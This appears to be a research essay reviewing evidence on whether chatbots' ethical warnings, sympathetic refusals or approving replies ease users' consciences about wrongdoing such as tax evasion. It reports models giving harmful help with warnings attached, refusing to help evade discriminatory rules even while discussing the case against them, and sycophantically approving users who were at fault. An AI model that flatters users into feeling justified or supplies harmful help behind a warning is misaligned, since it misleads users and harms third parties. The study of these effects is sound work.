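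The models differed a great deal. The figures below, for six of them, come from the shares that Anichkov and colleagues report.

| Model | Harmful replies, out of 279 | Share of harmful replies with a warning or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 57% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79 | 24% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 180 | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 199 | 40% |
| YandexGPT 5.1 | 212 | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 246 | 4% |

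Claude Sonnet 5 gave harmful help least often, but 57% of its 42 harmful replies included a warning. That percentage is rough because the sample is small. If ethical language makes wrongdoing easier to justify, a large share of the few harmful replies from the most cautious models could have that effect.

The requests looked like routine office work. Of the safe refusals by models outside the top three, 98% were for requests that at least one of the top three also refused. This suggests that some breaches are easier to recognize than others. Warnings may also depend on how easy a breach is to recognize, because they seem to be more common when the harm is obvious.

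In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) wrote 509 programming requests meant to be clearly harmful, involving copyright infringement, malware, and unfair or dangerous uses of software. They sent the requests to 70 models and sorted the replies into refusals, harmless information, harmful answers with a warning, and harmful answers without one. For malware, the most common replies were refusals and harmful answers with a warning, so harmful answers had a warning more often than not. For unfair or dangerous uses, harmful answers with and without a warning were about equally common. In both categories, the share of harmful answers with a warning was far above the 16% in the test of professional codes, although the models in *Code Red!* were older and the two teams defined harm differently.

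Kong and Moon found a similar contrast within one study, which asked five models how to use motivational interviewing to sell products. Motivational interviewing is a counseling technique for helping people change their behavior, for instance to drink less, and its founders consider any use of it in sales unethical. Each model answered 15 requests about neutral products, such as phones and diamonds, and 15 about harmful ones, such as alcohol and cigarettes. For neutral products, the models usually helped without any warning. For harmful ones, GPT-4 never helped, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each helped once, Llama 3.1 helped four times, and Llama 3.2 helped seven times, usually with an ethical warning.

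When Kong and Moon told the models to reflect on the purpose and ethics of the technique before answering, Llama 3.2 helped with one of the 15 harmful requests, down from seven, and still helped with all 15 neutral ones. Ethical reasoning can thus change whether a model helps as well as the language it uses, at least when the model already treats the request as suspect.

Models may combine ethical language with harmful help mostly for requests that are obviously wrong, such as using a quit-smoking technique to sell cigarettes. If so, moral credentials are unlikely to explain any effect these responses have, because credentials excuse only ambiguous acts.

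The frequencies also limit how much harm the framing could do overall. Suppose the framing had an effect of 0.15, the top of the working range for human licensing, and this raised the share of people who go through with an act from 30% to 35%. If 16% of those who receive harmful help also receive ethical framing, the share across the whole group would rise by about 0.8 percentage points. If half receive it, the share would rise by 2.5 points.

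### Disclaimers on ordinary advice

Much larger studies have counted disclaimers, but in ordinary advice rather than in responses to harmful requests. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models what they would recommend for 19 mental health cases, such as depression, insomnia and grief. Of 35,055 responses, 11% included a statement that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified to give medical advice. Twenty-one models included such a statement in fewer than 2% of their responses, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%.

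The 11% figure cannot be used to estimate how often models produce paired responses, because these disclaimers accompanied advice rather than harmful help. Since all 41 models answered the same questions, the results do show how much the use of disclaimers depends on the model. It also varied with who seemed to be asking, with disclaimers appearing in 14% of responses to patients and family members and 6% of responses to clinicians.

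Disclaimer rates also depend on what counts as a disclaimer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) counts only explicit statements about the model's own limits, not suggestions to see a doctor. By that definition, most models hardly ever give disclaimers, although they recommended seeing a professional in 85% of the same responses. If those recommendations counted, nearly every mental health response would contain a disclaimer.

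The two kinds of remark could also affect a user differently. If a chatbot tells the painter to see an accountant, the accountant might talk her out of her plan. A chatbot that says it isn't an accountant disclaims responsibility without giving her anything to do next.

### Whether a warning makes an answer safe

Al-Kaswan and colleagues classify a harmful answer with a warning as harmful, because users may ignore the warning, misunderstand it or regard it as a formality, while the content remains just as dangerous. They also worry that a warning creates a false sense of security by suggesting that the answer has adequate safeguards. They acknowledge the opposing view that a warning shows the model has recognized the risk, puts the information in context and encourages users to think about what they are doing.

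This dispute mixes two questions, one of which is whether the reply makes the act easier. On that question Al-Kaswan and colleagues are right, because instructions work equally well with a warning above them. Anichkov and colleagues follow the same principle, and never treat a breach as a lesser one because the model warned about it.

Neither study can show whether people who read the warning are less likely to act on the instructions, because neither had any users. A warning that deterred one reader in ten would prevent some harm without making the instructions any less harmful. Experiments on whether ethical reminders reduce cheating are better evidence on this point than any classification of replies.

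For *Code Red!*, three members of the team sorted 1,000 replies by hand, and one of the two main sources of disagreement was that someone had overlooked a brief caution in a long reply. Users who want working code have less reason to look for warnings than these labelers did, so they will probably miss more of them. A warning they miss can't make them feel better or worse about their request.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also object that a warning "merely shifts the responsibility to the user". This is a fair complaint about the safety of the content, but the shift could be an advantage for the user's conscience, because it works against the displacement of responsibility that Bandura described. If the chatbot has told the painter that the decision and its consequences are hers, she will find it harder to blame the chatbot. However, she might feel that reading the warning was itself a way of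 taking the ethics seriously, and then carry on.

### Ethical language without the help

The reverse of a paired response discusses the ethics of the request, sometimes sympathetically, but withholds the help. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied such replies in *Blind Refusal*, using 1,290 invented requests for help getting around a rule. Most involved a rule that was hard to defend, such as a housing policy that discriminated by family status. The rest involved fair rules, for comparison.

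Eighteen model configurations gave usable help in 24.6% of replies to requests to break indefensible rules, compared with 4.2% for fair rules. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped in 8% to 11% of the indefensible cases. Grok 4 helped in 58% of them, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to evade fair rules, so it was more permissive overall but not much better at distinguishing the two kinds of rules.

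In 56.5% of refusals, the model had engaged with the case against the rule, meaning that it treated whether the rule deserved to be obeyed as an open question. Pattison and colleagues take this as evidence that the models can reason about unfair rules but that this reasoning does not affect what they do. Their other figures support this, because engagement was almost as common in refusals as in replies that helped. The rate across all replies was 57.5%, which implies a rate of about 61% when the model helped. The true rates are probably lower, because human reviewers found that the judge model credited replies with engagement too readily.

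These figures also imply that about 15% of replies both helped and discussed the case against the rule. This is the closest figure to a count of paired responses that give reasons why an act may be acceptable. It is imperfect because a reply can discuss an argument and reject it, and because helping someone evade a discriminatory housing rule is arguably not harmful.

A sympathetic refusal might still influence the user. If a chatbot tells the painter that the tax rules do treat small traders badly but that it can't help her evade them, it has still given her a justification for evasion, and she can probably find instructions elsewhere.

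Van Nuenen's study of relationship advice suggests that models express sympathy more often than they give permission. It compared four models' replies with the most popular comments on 11,565 posts to a Reddit forum. The models mentioned "red flags" about as often as the commenters did, but seldom told anyone to leave. Language that permitted action outnumbered language that only affirmed or sympathized by five to one in the comments, but the ratio was about one to four in the models' replies.

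The gap between the models and the commenters widened when the commenters agreed with one another. Van Nuenen selected 153 posts, many about controlling partners or infidelity, where at least 70% of the comments favored leaving. On an index of how far advice leaned towards leaving, the top comments scored 0.87 and the models between 0.34 and 0.57. The study relied on lists of words and phrases, which can misclassify a sentence, and the forum's users are unusually quick to recommend a breakup. Van Nuenen also chose inexpensive models rather than frontier ones to save money.

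People asking about a bad relationship are not asking for help with wrongdoing, so the pattern may not hold for harmful requests. If it does, the painter is more likely to read that her frustration is understandable than that hiding the cash is acceptable. It is unknown whether such sympathy makes a dubious act easier to justify.

### What developers ask for

The largest developers publish principles for how their models should behave. OpenAI's main document is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that it covers both firm limits, such as avoiding extremist content, and matters of tone, such as expressing empathy. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a list of principles it calls a constitution, and says it aims to make them helpful, honest and harmless.

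In announcing an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI described one part as balancing the user's autonomy against precautions to avoid facilitating harm, and another as setting a warm and empathetic default style. These aims can conflict when a request is dubious. Adding ethical remarks to harmful help does nothing to reduce the harm, but it may look like a way to satisfy all of these aims, because the help respects the user's autonomy and the remarks acknowledge the harm.

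Earlier safety training taught models to decide whether to refuse by judging the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, describes a newer method, safe completions, that judges the reply instead. The model loses reward for unsafe content in proportion to its severity, and gains reward for helping, either directly or by pointing the user to something safer. GPT-5, which was trained this way, gave fewer flat refusals than the earlier model o3 and more partial answers that left out actionable detail. Its remaining failures were also less severe than o3's.

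Under such a scheme, a warning alone should do little to reduce the penalty, which depends on what else the reply contains. If the training worked perfectly, the painter might get the remarks on honesty and a general account of which income is taxable, but no instructions for hiding any. Responses that combine ethical language with harmful help would then occur only when the training failed or when the developer's rules did not cover the harm, as with many breaches of professional codes.

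### What users prefer

Users may not welcome this restraint. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 Americans rate replies to questions that could have innocent or malicious motives. For a question asking for classic jokes, some participants read that they were collecting jokes for a coffee-table book, and others that they wanted jokes to use against a group of people. Each question received one of five kinds of reply: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, a vague partial answer or a full answer.

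Participants preferred full answers whichever motive they had been given. They liked partial answers next best, then refusals with reasons, then flat refusals. Partial answers reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested seldom gave partial answers without being instructed to, and the reward models that developers use to score replies in training often ranked partial answers last.

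The kind of reply also predicted how participants thought the model ought to behave, even when the analysis controlled for their motive. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model's behavior shapes users' ethical judgments. The participants were judging the model, so the study doesn't show whether the effect extends to judgments of their own conduct, which would be important. They may also have rated a reply as more ethical simply because it gave them what they wanted.

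Liking a reply is different from being influenced by it. The painter might find a lecture on honesty irritating and still declare all her income, or enjoy a friendly answer and forget it by the time she fills in the form. The participants in this study were playing assigned roles and had no chance to act on what they read. The researchers also screened out harmful content, and none of the five kinds of reply combined help with a warning, so the ratings do not even show whether people like paired responses.

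## Whether users can borrow a licence from the system or earn one by consulting it

The house painter might borrow a licence from a chatbot that seems ethical, or earn one by asking it about the ethics or reading its warning. Either way, several things would have to happen.

| Step | Borrowing a licence | Earning a licence |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Replies that make the chatbot seem ethical | Her question about right and wrong, or a warning she reads |
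| What changes in her | She thinks better of herself because of her connection with it | She thinks better of herself because she took the ethics seriously |
| What comes out | She hides the cash with less guilt | She hides the cash with less guilt |
| Where it could break | She feels no connection with the chatbot | Asking or reading seems too trivial or too self-interested to count |

### Licences from a group

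Most of the evidence on borrowing comes from experiments on vicarious licensing, in which someone else does the good deed. Maryam Kouchaki published five such studies in 2011, all on prejudice. In one, participants who heard that their group was more moral than similar groups were more willing to say that a job suited White people better than African-Americans. In another, participants who learned that members of their group had selected a Hispanic applicant gave Hispanic applicants worse ratings for a stereotypically White job.

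Kouchaki also found that learning about the group's good conduct raised participants' opinion of their own morality, and that this higher opinion statistically accounted for the harsher ratings. People who identified strongly with the group gave harsher ratings than people who did not. In the final study, Kouchaki manipulated identification rather than just measuring it, and separated the good deed from the participants' own task. Participants who first saw a member of their group make an unprejudiced hiring decision were more likely to reject an African-American man for a stereotypically White job.

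These results conflict with an assumption behind *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, which left out vicarious studies on the grounds that other people's good deeds should not, in theory, affect a participant's self-image or reputation. Kouchaki found that such deeds can affect self-image.

Still, there are reasons to doubt the effect. Kouchaki's participants made the same kind of hiring judgment as Monin and Miller's, and the registered report that repeated Monin and Miller's experiment found almost no licensing by ethnicity, even from people's own choices. Acierno (2020), in *Can Good Groups Create Immoral Individuals?*, tested vicarious licensing with political parties. Acierno predicted that people who learned about their party's moral actions would behave less morally, especially if they identified strongly with the party. Three studies gave no strong support for either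 prediction. The work is an undergraduate thesis and carries limited weight, but many people care about their party, so the effect should have had a good chance of appearing.

### Licences from a friend

A user's relationship with a chatbot may be more like knowing one person than belonging to a group. *Taking Close Others' Environmental Behavior Into Account When Striking the Moral Balance?* (Meijers, Noordewier and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies on whether a friend's good deed for the environment makes people less careful about it themselves.

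In the first study, 63 Americans thought of a close friend or partner and read that this person was buying a refrigerator. Some read that the person chose an energy-efficient model to help the environment, and others read that the person chose one that matched the kitchen. Those who read about the environmental choice then reported weaker intentions to protect the environment, averaging 4.54 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.17 for the others. In the second study, students imagined either a close friend or an acquaintance sorting waste for recycling. They then played a factory manager deciding how much of the time to run expensive pollution filters. Those who had imagined a friend chose to run the filters 58% of the time, compared with 67% for those who had imagined an acquaintance. This study had no neutral group, so imagining a friend may have lowered the figure, or imagining an acquaintance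 may have raised it.

The other two studies compared a friend who behaved well with a friend who behaved badly, and neither found a significant difference on that comparison. Meijers and colleagues pooled them with the refrigerator study and found a licensing effect of 0.43, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.83. That figure is probably too high, because the table for the fourth study appears to swap two groups' results. With those results in the order that the text and the significance tests imply, the three studies average about 0.3. Kuper and Bott's line for publication bias predicts roughly the same figure for studies this small even if the true effect is near zero.

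Xiao, Zhan and Zhong (2026), in *Breaking the vicarious trap*, report much larger effects. Chinese students recalled something a friend or partner had done, then made ten choices between earning money while causing carbon emissions and earning nothing while causing none. In the first study, students who recalled a good deed for the environment turned down the money 56% of the time, compared with 73% for students who recalled something unrelated. The gap is more than one standard deviation, several times the average effect in studies of people's own good deeds.

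However, students who recalled a friend harming the environment turned down the money just as rarely, 57% of the time. Xiao, Zhan and Zhong suggest that a friend's good deed gives people moral credit, while a friend's bad deed makes bad behavior look normal. That may be right, but it would be a coincidence for two different processes to reduce refusals by almost the same amount, and the drops were also nearly identical when students recalled their own good and bad deeds. A simpler possibility is that recalling any deed to do with the environment, good or bad, made students less likely to turn down the money, whoever had done it.

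### Credentials from one's own associations

People also try to prove their decency by pointing to their friends, as in the cliché "some of my best friends are Black". *Moral Credentialing by Association* (Bradley-Geist, King and colleagues, 2010) tested whether this works. Participants wrote about their own experiences with Black or Hispanic people, and any credential came from what those experiences implied about the participant, not from a friend's good deed.

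In the first study, White people in Houston read Monin and Miller's police story. Beforehand, one group could choose whether to write about a positive or a negative experience with a Black person, and all but one person chose a positive one. The researchers told a second group to write about a positive experience, and a third group wrote nothing. Participants rated the job on a scale where 4 meant that it suited both races equally and higher numbers favored a White officer. The group with a choice averaged 4.29, the instructed group 3.76 and the group that wrote nothing 3.86. Having a choice seemed to make the difference, though each group had only about 15 to 20 people.

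The later studies had less clear results. With Hispanic people instead of Black people, the job ratings did not differ, but participants who chose to write about a positive experience tolerated the police force's prejudice more than those who wrote nothing. In a further study, the researchers told participants that people who write about negative experiences tend to be more prejudiced, or less happy and successful. This gave participants a selfish reason to choose the positive topic, and those who chose it showed no more bias than those instructed to write about it.

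Students who wrote about a Black friend were more tolerant of the racist police force than those who wrote about a Black acquaintance, but mainly when they described a negative experience. When the experience was positive, the difference was not significant. Writing about a bad experience may simply have put participants in a worse mood towards the friend's group.

Donnelly and colleagues included a similar experiment in their audit, in which people wrote about a positive experience with a Hispanic or a non-Hispanic person, but it was not one of the two that showed licensing. The one clear success, Berger and colleagues' study of income reporting, may fit the idea of borrowing better, because the social purpose belonged to the platform where participants earned their money. But earning money there also meant taking part in the platform's work, so participants may have felt that they had done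 something good themselves.

For AI users, choosing a chatbot is the nearest equivalent to choosing a friend. The painter might take her choice as evidence of her own good character if she picked the chatbot for its developer's reputation for caring about ethics, but the choice is no evidence of her character if she picked it because it was free or came with her phone. On this view, her licence would depend on why she uses the system and hardly at all on the ethical framing in a particular reply, so it would be just as strong if the chatbot helped her without any ethical framing.

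### Whether users identify with a chatbot

Borrowing a licence seems to require a close relationship. Xiao, Zhan and Zhong had students rate their closeness to other people on a seven-point scale of increasingly overlapping circles. On average, students rated family members at 4.9 and loved ones at 5.7. Recalling a family member's good deed made no significant difference to their choices. If that result holds, the painter would have to feel closer to a chatbot than these students felt to their families before its good conduct could license her. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening as a companion might feel that close to it, but someone asking a tax question probably does not.

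An acquaintance's good behavior may even have the opposite effect. In the fourth study by Meijers and colleagues, participants read about an acquaintance who either sorted the waste from a party or dumped it all in the wrong bin. Those who read that the acquaintance sorted it reported greener intentions (4.24 against 3.82), after adjustment for how environmentally minded they were. If a chatbot is more like an acquaintance than a friend, its remarks on honesty should make the painter slightly more honest.

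People rate models' moral judgment highly. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 American adults read ten pairs of short passages on why an act, such as robbing a stranger at gunpoint, was or was not wrong. A student in an introductory philosophy course had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4 had written the other. Participants didn't know this, and they rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the author seemed. The researchers had picked the best of the students' answers, which made the comparison harder for GPT-4. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly above that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist.

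Aharoni and colleagues worry that such ratings could lead people to accept harmful moral guidance uncritically. That concern about persuasion is reasonable, but the ratings are not enough to show that moral standing passes from the model to the user. Participants rated the virtue of an unnamed author, not their own. People can also admire someone without identifying with them. Members of a congregation may think their priest a far better person than they are without feeling that the priest's virtue entitles them to sin. If anything, an impressive moral example might make the painter feel worse about herself by comparison.

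An experiment would show that users borrow a licence from the system only if the ethical framing raised their opinion of their own morality, did so more among users who felt close to the system, and led those users to behave worse. Kouchaki found this pattern with human groups. Ratings of how moral a model seems cover only the starting point of this process.

### Earning a licence by asking

The painter might instead ask the chatbot whether it is wrong to leave some cash off her tax return. Asking is her own act, so any licence she earned this way would be ordinary self-licensing, and the estimates for people's own good deeds would apply. For people who are alone and unobserved, those estimates are near zero after correction.

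Asking takes almost no effort, which could make licensing more likely. Donnelly and colleagues cite Gneezy and colleagues' finding that good deeds that cost nothing led to licensing, while costly ones led to consistency. They also cite Thunström's finding that people who sent "thoughts and prayers" gave less to charity afterward. Like a prayer, a question about ethics lets someone show concern without giving anything up. But the audit also repeated an experiment in which Christians prayed before making a donation, and it reproduced neither of the experiment's two licensing results.

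The reason for asking may matter more than what the user gives up by asking. Bradley-Geist and colleagues' participants gained no special credential from a choice that was in their own interest. If the painter raises the ethics only because she expects the chatbot to refuse otherwise, her reason is selfish and she has little cause to feel proud of asking. Another study by Bradley-Geist and colleagues offers weak evidence that people collect credentials in advance. Some participants knew that they would soon have to argue against hiring quotas for Hispanic people. Given a choice, 71% of them wrote about a Hispanic friend rather than a stranger, compared with 56% of participants who had no such warning, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

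### Sitting through a warning

When the painter asks a practical question and the chatbot adds an unrequested warning about honesty, she has done even less to earn a licence. In the Houston study, people who wrote something positive because they were told to showed no more bias than people who wrote nothing, and reading a warning before some instructions takes less effort than writing a paragraph.

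The largest relevant experiment suggests that moral reminders have little effect on cheating either way. In a 2008 study by Mazar, Amir and Ariely, participants reported how many number puzzles they had solved and could cheat by overstating the number. Those who first recalled the Ten Commandments claimed 1.45 fewer puzzles than a comparison group. The *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* combined 25 attempts to repeat the study. In its main analysis of 4,674 people, participants given the moral reminder claimed 0.11 more puzzles than the comparison group (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31).

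If a reminder licensed cheating, people would claim more puzzles, so the same interval also limits how large that effect could be. The original study's figures imply a standard deviation of about three puzzles. If the replications had a similar spread, even the top of the interval would be only about 0.1 standard deviations. A warning about tax evasion is more specific than the Ten Commandments and might deter or annoy people more. Still, the replications show little sign that moral language alone frees people to cheat.

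Other people do not treat a warning against a selfish choice as a licence to make it. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) studied how people punish selfish choices made after advice. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some had first read advice from a person or from GPT-4 that recommended one option. A separate group of 633 American evaluators could then spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point took three from the decision-maker.

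| Advice before the selfish choice | Average points evaluators spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| Selfish advice | 4.34 |
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Prosocial advice | 6.12 |

Evaluators thought worse of someone who heard the case for generosity and ignored it than of someone who heard no advice. The punishment was the same whether the advice came from a person or from GPT-4. Evaluators were told only which option the advice recommended and did not read the advice itself. Each evaluator also judged every combination, which may have drawn attention to the contrast between them.

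A paired response gives the painter both kinds of advice, first warning her against the act and then helping her do it. Her neighbors would probably judge her more harshly if they learned about the warning, and perhaps more leniently if they heard only about the instructions. When she judges herself, she can choose which half to dwell on. Unlike her, the evaluators had no interest in excusing anyone, so Leib and colleagues' results do not rule out that she finds a warning reassuring.

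### Advisers who disclose a bias

Research shows that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In experiments that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had a better view of the jars. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who disclosed this gave more inflated advice than those who did not, and the people they advised discounted it too little to offset the extra inflation. Later work by Sunita Sah and colleagues found that clients can trust advice less after a disclosure and yet feel more pressure to follow it, because ignoring it would imply that they think the adviser is corrupt.

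In the coin experiments, advisers who have warned the client may feel licensed to exaggerate, and clients trust the advice too much. The painter is in the client's position, so only the excessive trust applies directly to her. If the advisers' licence has a counterpart in AI, developers would be more likely to feel it. Staff who believe that a warning makes a harmful answer acceptable might allow help that they would otherwise have blocked, but the coin experiments did not test anything like this.

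Excessive trust is also different from a licence. If the chatbot says it isn't a tax adviser and the painter follows its instructions anyway, she may simply believe that they will work, without feeling any less guilty. The pressure that Sah found may be weaker with a chatbot, unless users worry about seeming to accuse it of something. The painter also has less reason to discount the advice than clients in the coin experiments did, because she expects to gain by following it, whereas they lost out.

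### Whether a chatbot counts as an audience

Licensing appeared mainly in experiments where someone could see what participants did, so it matters whether a user alone with a chatbot feels observed. If not, the estimate near zero applies. If so, the much larger estimate for observed participants becomes relevant, but only to the painter's questions, because the chatbot never receives her tax return. After asking whether it is wrong to hide income, she might feel able to ask more bluntly how much she can leave out before the tax office notices. But a licence based on reputation gives her no particular reason to hide more on the form.

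A user might also think of human observers, such as company staff who read conversations or investigators who obtain them. This should make her more careful, since these people could get her into trouble. A warning would add to the risk, because she could no longer claim ignorance and because Leib and colleagues' evaluators punished selfishness more after good advice.

Publicity also removed the effect in a second study by Xiao, Zhan and Zhong. When students believed their written memory would stay anonymous, recalling a friend's good deed lowered the share of carbon-neutral choices from 60% to 42%. When the researchers asked for their names and said that future participants would read the memory, the figures were 66% and 64%. This runs against the idea that an audience encourages licensing. But the students' later choices stayed private in both cases, so the study did not test what happens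 when someone watches the doubtful act itself.

### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that users can borrow a licence from a chatbot is weak. Kouchaki's studies describe a plausible process, and some small studies of friends offer some support, but the results are inconsistent. Most also depend on a closeness that few people are likely to feel towards a tool they use for tasks such as answering tax questions. The idea would be most worth testing among people who treat a chatbot as a companion.

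The idea that users can earn a licence by asking about the ethics also has weak support, although it needs fewer assumptions than the idea that they borrow one, because the user does something herself. It is most plausible when someone asks sincerely, gets a reassuring answer and takes having asked as proof of good faith. In that case, the effect of asking would be hard to separate from the effect of the reassurance.

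The evidence is weakest for the idea that users earn a licence by sitting through a warning they didn't request. The best data on moral reminders allow at most a very small effect, and outsiders blame people more for ignoring good advice. For a developer worried about paired responses, the warning is less of a concern than remarks that approve of the user or give her reasons to go ahead.

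## Whether a system's approval makes people surer they are right

A chatbot could also ease the house painter's conscience just by taking her side. Suppose she mentions that she left a few cash jobs off last year's tax return, and the chatbot replies that she was doing her best to keep a small business going under rules that are hard on people like her. Because the reply approves of her act and gives it a respectable motive, she may feel surer that she was justified and leave off more jobs this year. There is good evidence that approval makes people surer they were right, but much less that it changes what they do next.

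### How often models approve

A system can express approval without sounding flattering. A news article from Stanford (2026) describes a user who asked a model whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Models rarely told users outright that they were right, and this neutral, academic wording may be one reason users did not notice the approval.

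Research led by Myra Cheng at Stanford, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), began by measuring how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in more detail. A model sorted each reply into explicit disapproval, explicit approval, implicit approval or neutral. The approval rate is the share of explicit approvals among all replies that explicitly approved or disapproved.

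| What users wrote | Messages | Human approval rate | Models' average approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Posts whose authors a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful acts | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

The paper's headline figure is that models approve 49% more often than people do. This appears to be the average gap in the first two rows, in percentage points. The human rate in the second row is zero because the researchers picked only posts where the forum had blamed the poster.

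The third row is the most relevant to harmful requests. It includes people who considered forging a former supervisor's signature or pretending they had already sent some documents. However, the typical model took an explicit stand in only about 1,430 of its 6,560 replies, and explicitly approved in roughly one reply in ten. Simply helping counted as implicit approval, which the main results leave out because human labelers could not reliably tell it from neutrality.

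### What approval did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, such as disagreements over household responsibilities or conflicts with relatives. In each case, the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Participants read either a reply that approved of their conduct or one that agreed with the forum. They then wrote a message to the other person. They also rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior.

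In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. When they gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without special instructions, those models approved at rates similar to the approving version's, so that version was not unusually flattering.

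The table shows the difference in average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, between people who received approval and people who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of imagined disputes | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Second set of imagined disputes | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live conversation about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

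Judging by the reported margins of error, the live conversation shifted people's feeling of being right by about 0.6 standard deviations and their willingness to make amends by about 0.25. Both are well above the range of zero to 0.15 that seems reasonable for moral licensing. But after an approving conversation, people's average willingness to make amends was still slightly above the middle of the scale.

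In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Writing a letter is closer to actual behavior than giving a rating, but the analysis was exploratory.

Participants also preferred the approving replies, rating their quality 9% to 15% higher across the experiments. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the approving chatbot's competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more, and they were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

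The first two experiments also tested whether a reply's tone or apparent source changed its influence. In one, half of the replies sounded warm and friendly and half sounded machine-like, but tone made no detectable difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the other, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed it came from an AI, but it did not influence them more. The verdict seems to have mattered far more than the tone or the source. If so, considerate language would do little to reassure the painter that she was right unless it implied as much.

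People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected by its approval. The researchers measured this impression rather than manipulating it, so some other difference between participants may explain the result. Still, a few balanced remarks about fairness could make a chatbot seem more objective, and its approval might then affect users more.

Warning people that a chatbot flatters its users does not seem to reduce its influence on them much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on chatbots that gave advice about personal conflicts. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot, but did not meaningfully reduce people's belief that they were right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

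### The missing person and the missing comparison

Approving replies may have this effect because they keep the user's attention on her own side of the story. In an exploratory analysis of the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues found that the approving chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving one did. It raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies.

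The same instructions changed both the chatbot's verdict and how often it mentioned the other person, so the experiment cannot show whether leaving that person out made participants less willing to apologize. The possibility matters for tax evasion because it has no obvious victim. Other taxpayers will probably not come up in the painter's conversation unless the chatbot mentions them. A warning that mentions them at least brings them to her attention.

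None of the three experiments had a neutral group, which is a more serious limitation and one that many licensing studies share. The difference could come from approval, disapproval or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) handles the problem better in its studies of social life by comparing an agreeable AI with one that presents several perspectives without taking sides. Two of its studies also include an AI that challenges the user.

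Feeling surer of being right is sometimes justified. The imagined disputes could be judged against the forum's verdict, but nobody knew who had been at fault in the real ones. Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts in which people could plausibly change their minds.

That choice also makes the results harder to apply to the painter, whose case is much less ambiguous. Approval of an ambiguous act might work like a moral credential. The 2025 version suggests that unwarranted approval creates "an illusory sense of credentialing", citing Monin and Miller. But the participants had done no good deed, and the experiments did not test whether approval works this way.

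### Compared with what?

Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, objects that the harm a chatbot does depends on what its users would have done without it. After a quarrel, many people would talk to a spouse or a friend. They would probably find more sympathy there than from a chatbot told to find their conduct unacceptable, and the spouse or friend might take their side more readily than an ordinary chatbot does. Cheng and colleagues compared chatbot replies with those of strangers on Reddit and professional advice columnists, whom most people would not have asked.

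Tappin points out that a drug can look beneficial compared with a placebo but useless compared with an existing treatment. Similarly, whether a chatbot seems worthwhile for reducing loneliness depends on what it replaces. In one experiment, 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes talking to a stranger online, while 15 minutes of YouTube did not reduce it.

The objection weakens any claim that approving chatbots leave people worse off overall. Cheng and colleagues come close to claiming this when they write that uncritical approval may leave users "worse off than if they had not sought advice at all", but none of their experiments included people who received no advice. The objection also makes the 49% figure less alarming, because without a chatbot the painter might ask a brother-in-law who hides half his own income.

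Tappin's objection does not weaken the finding that people feel surer after an approving reply than after a disapproving one. Tappin accepts this finding and says the study is well designed to measure it. Comparing two replies is the right approach for a developer deciding how a model should respond once somebody has asked it for advice. The comparison between paired responses and plain help is of the same kind, so the objection does not weaken it either. The objection would matter if someone used the result to estimate how much wrongdoing chatbots add.

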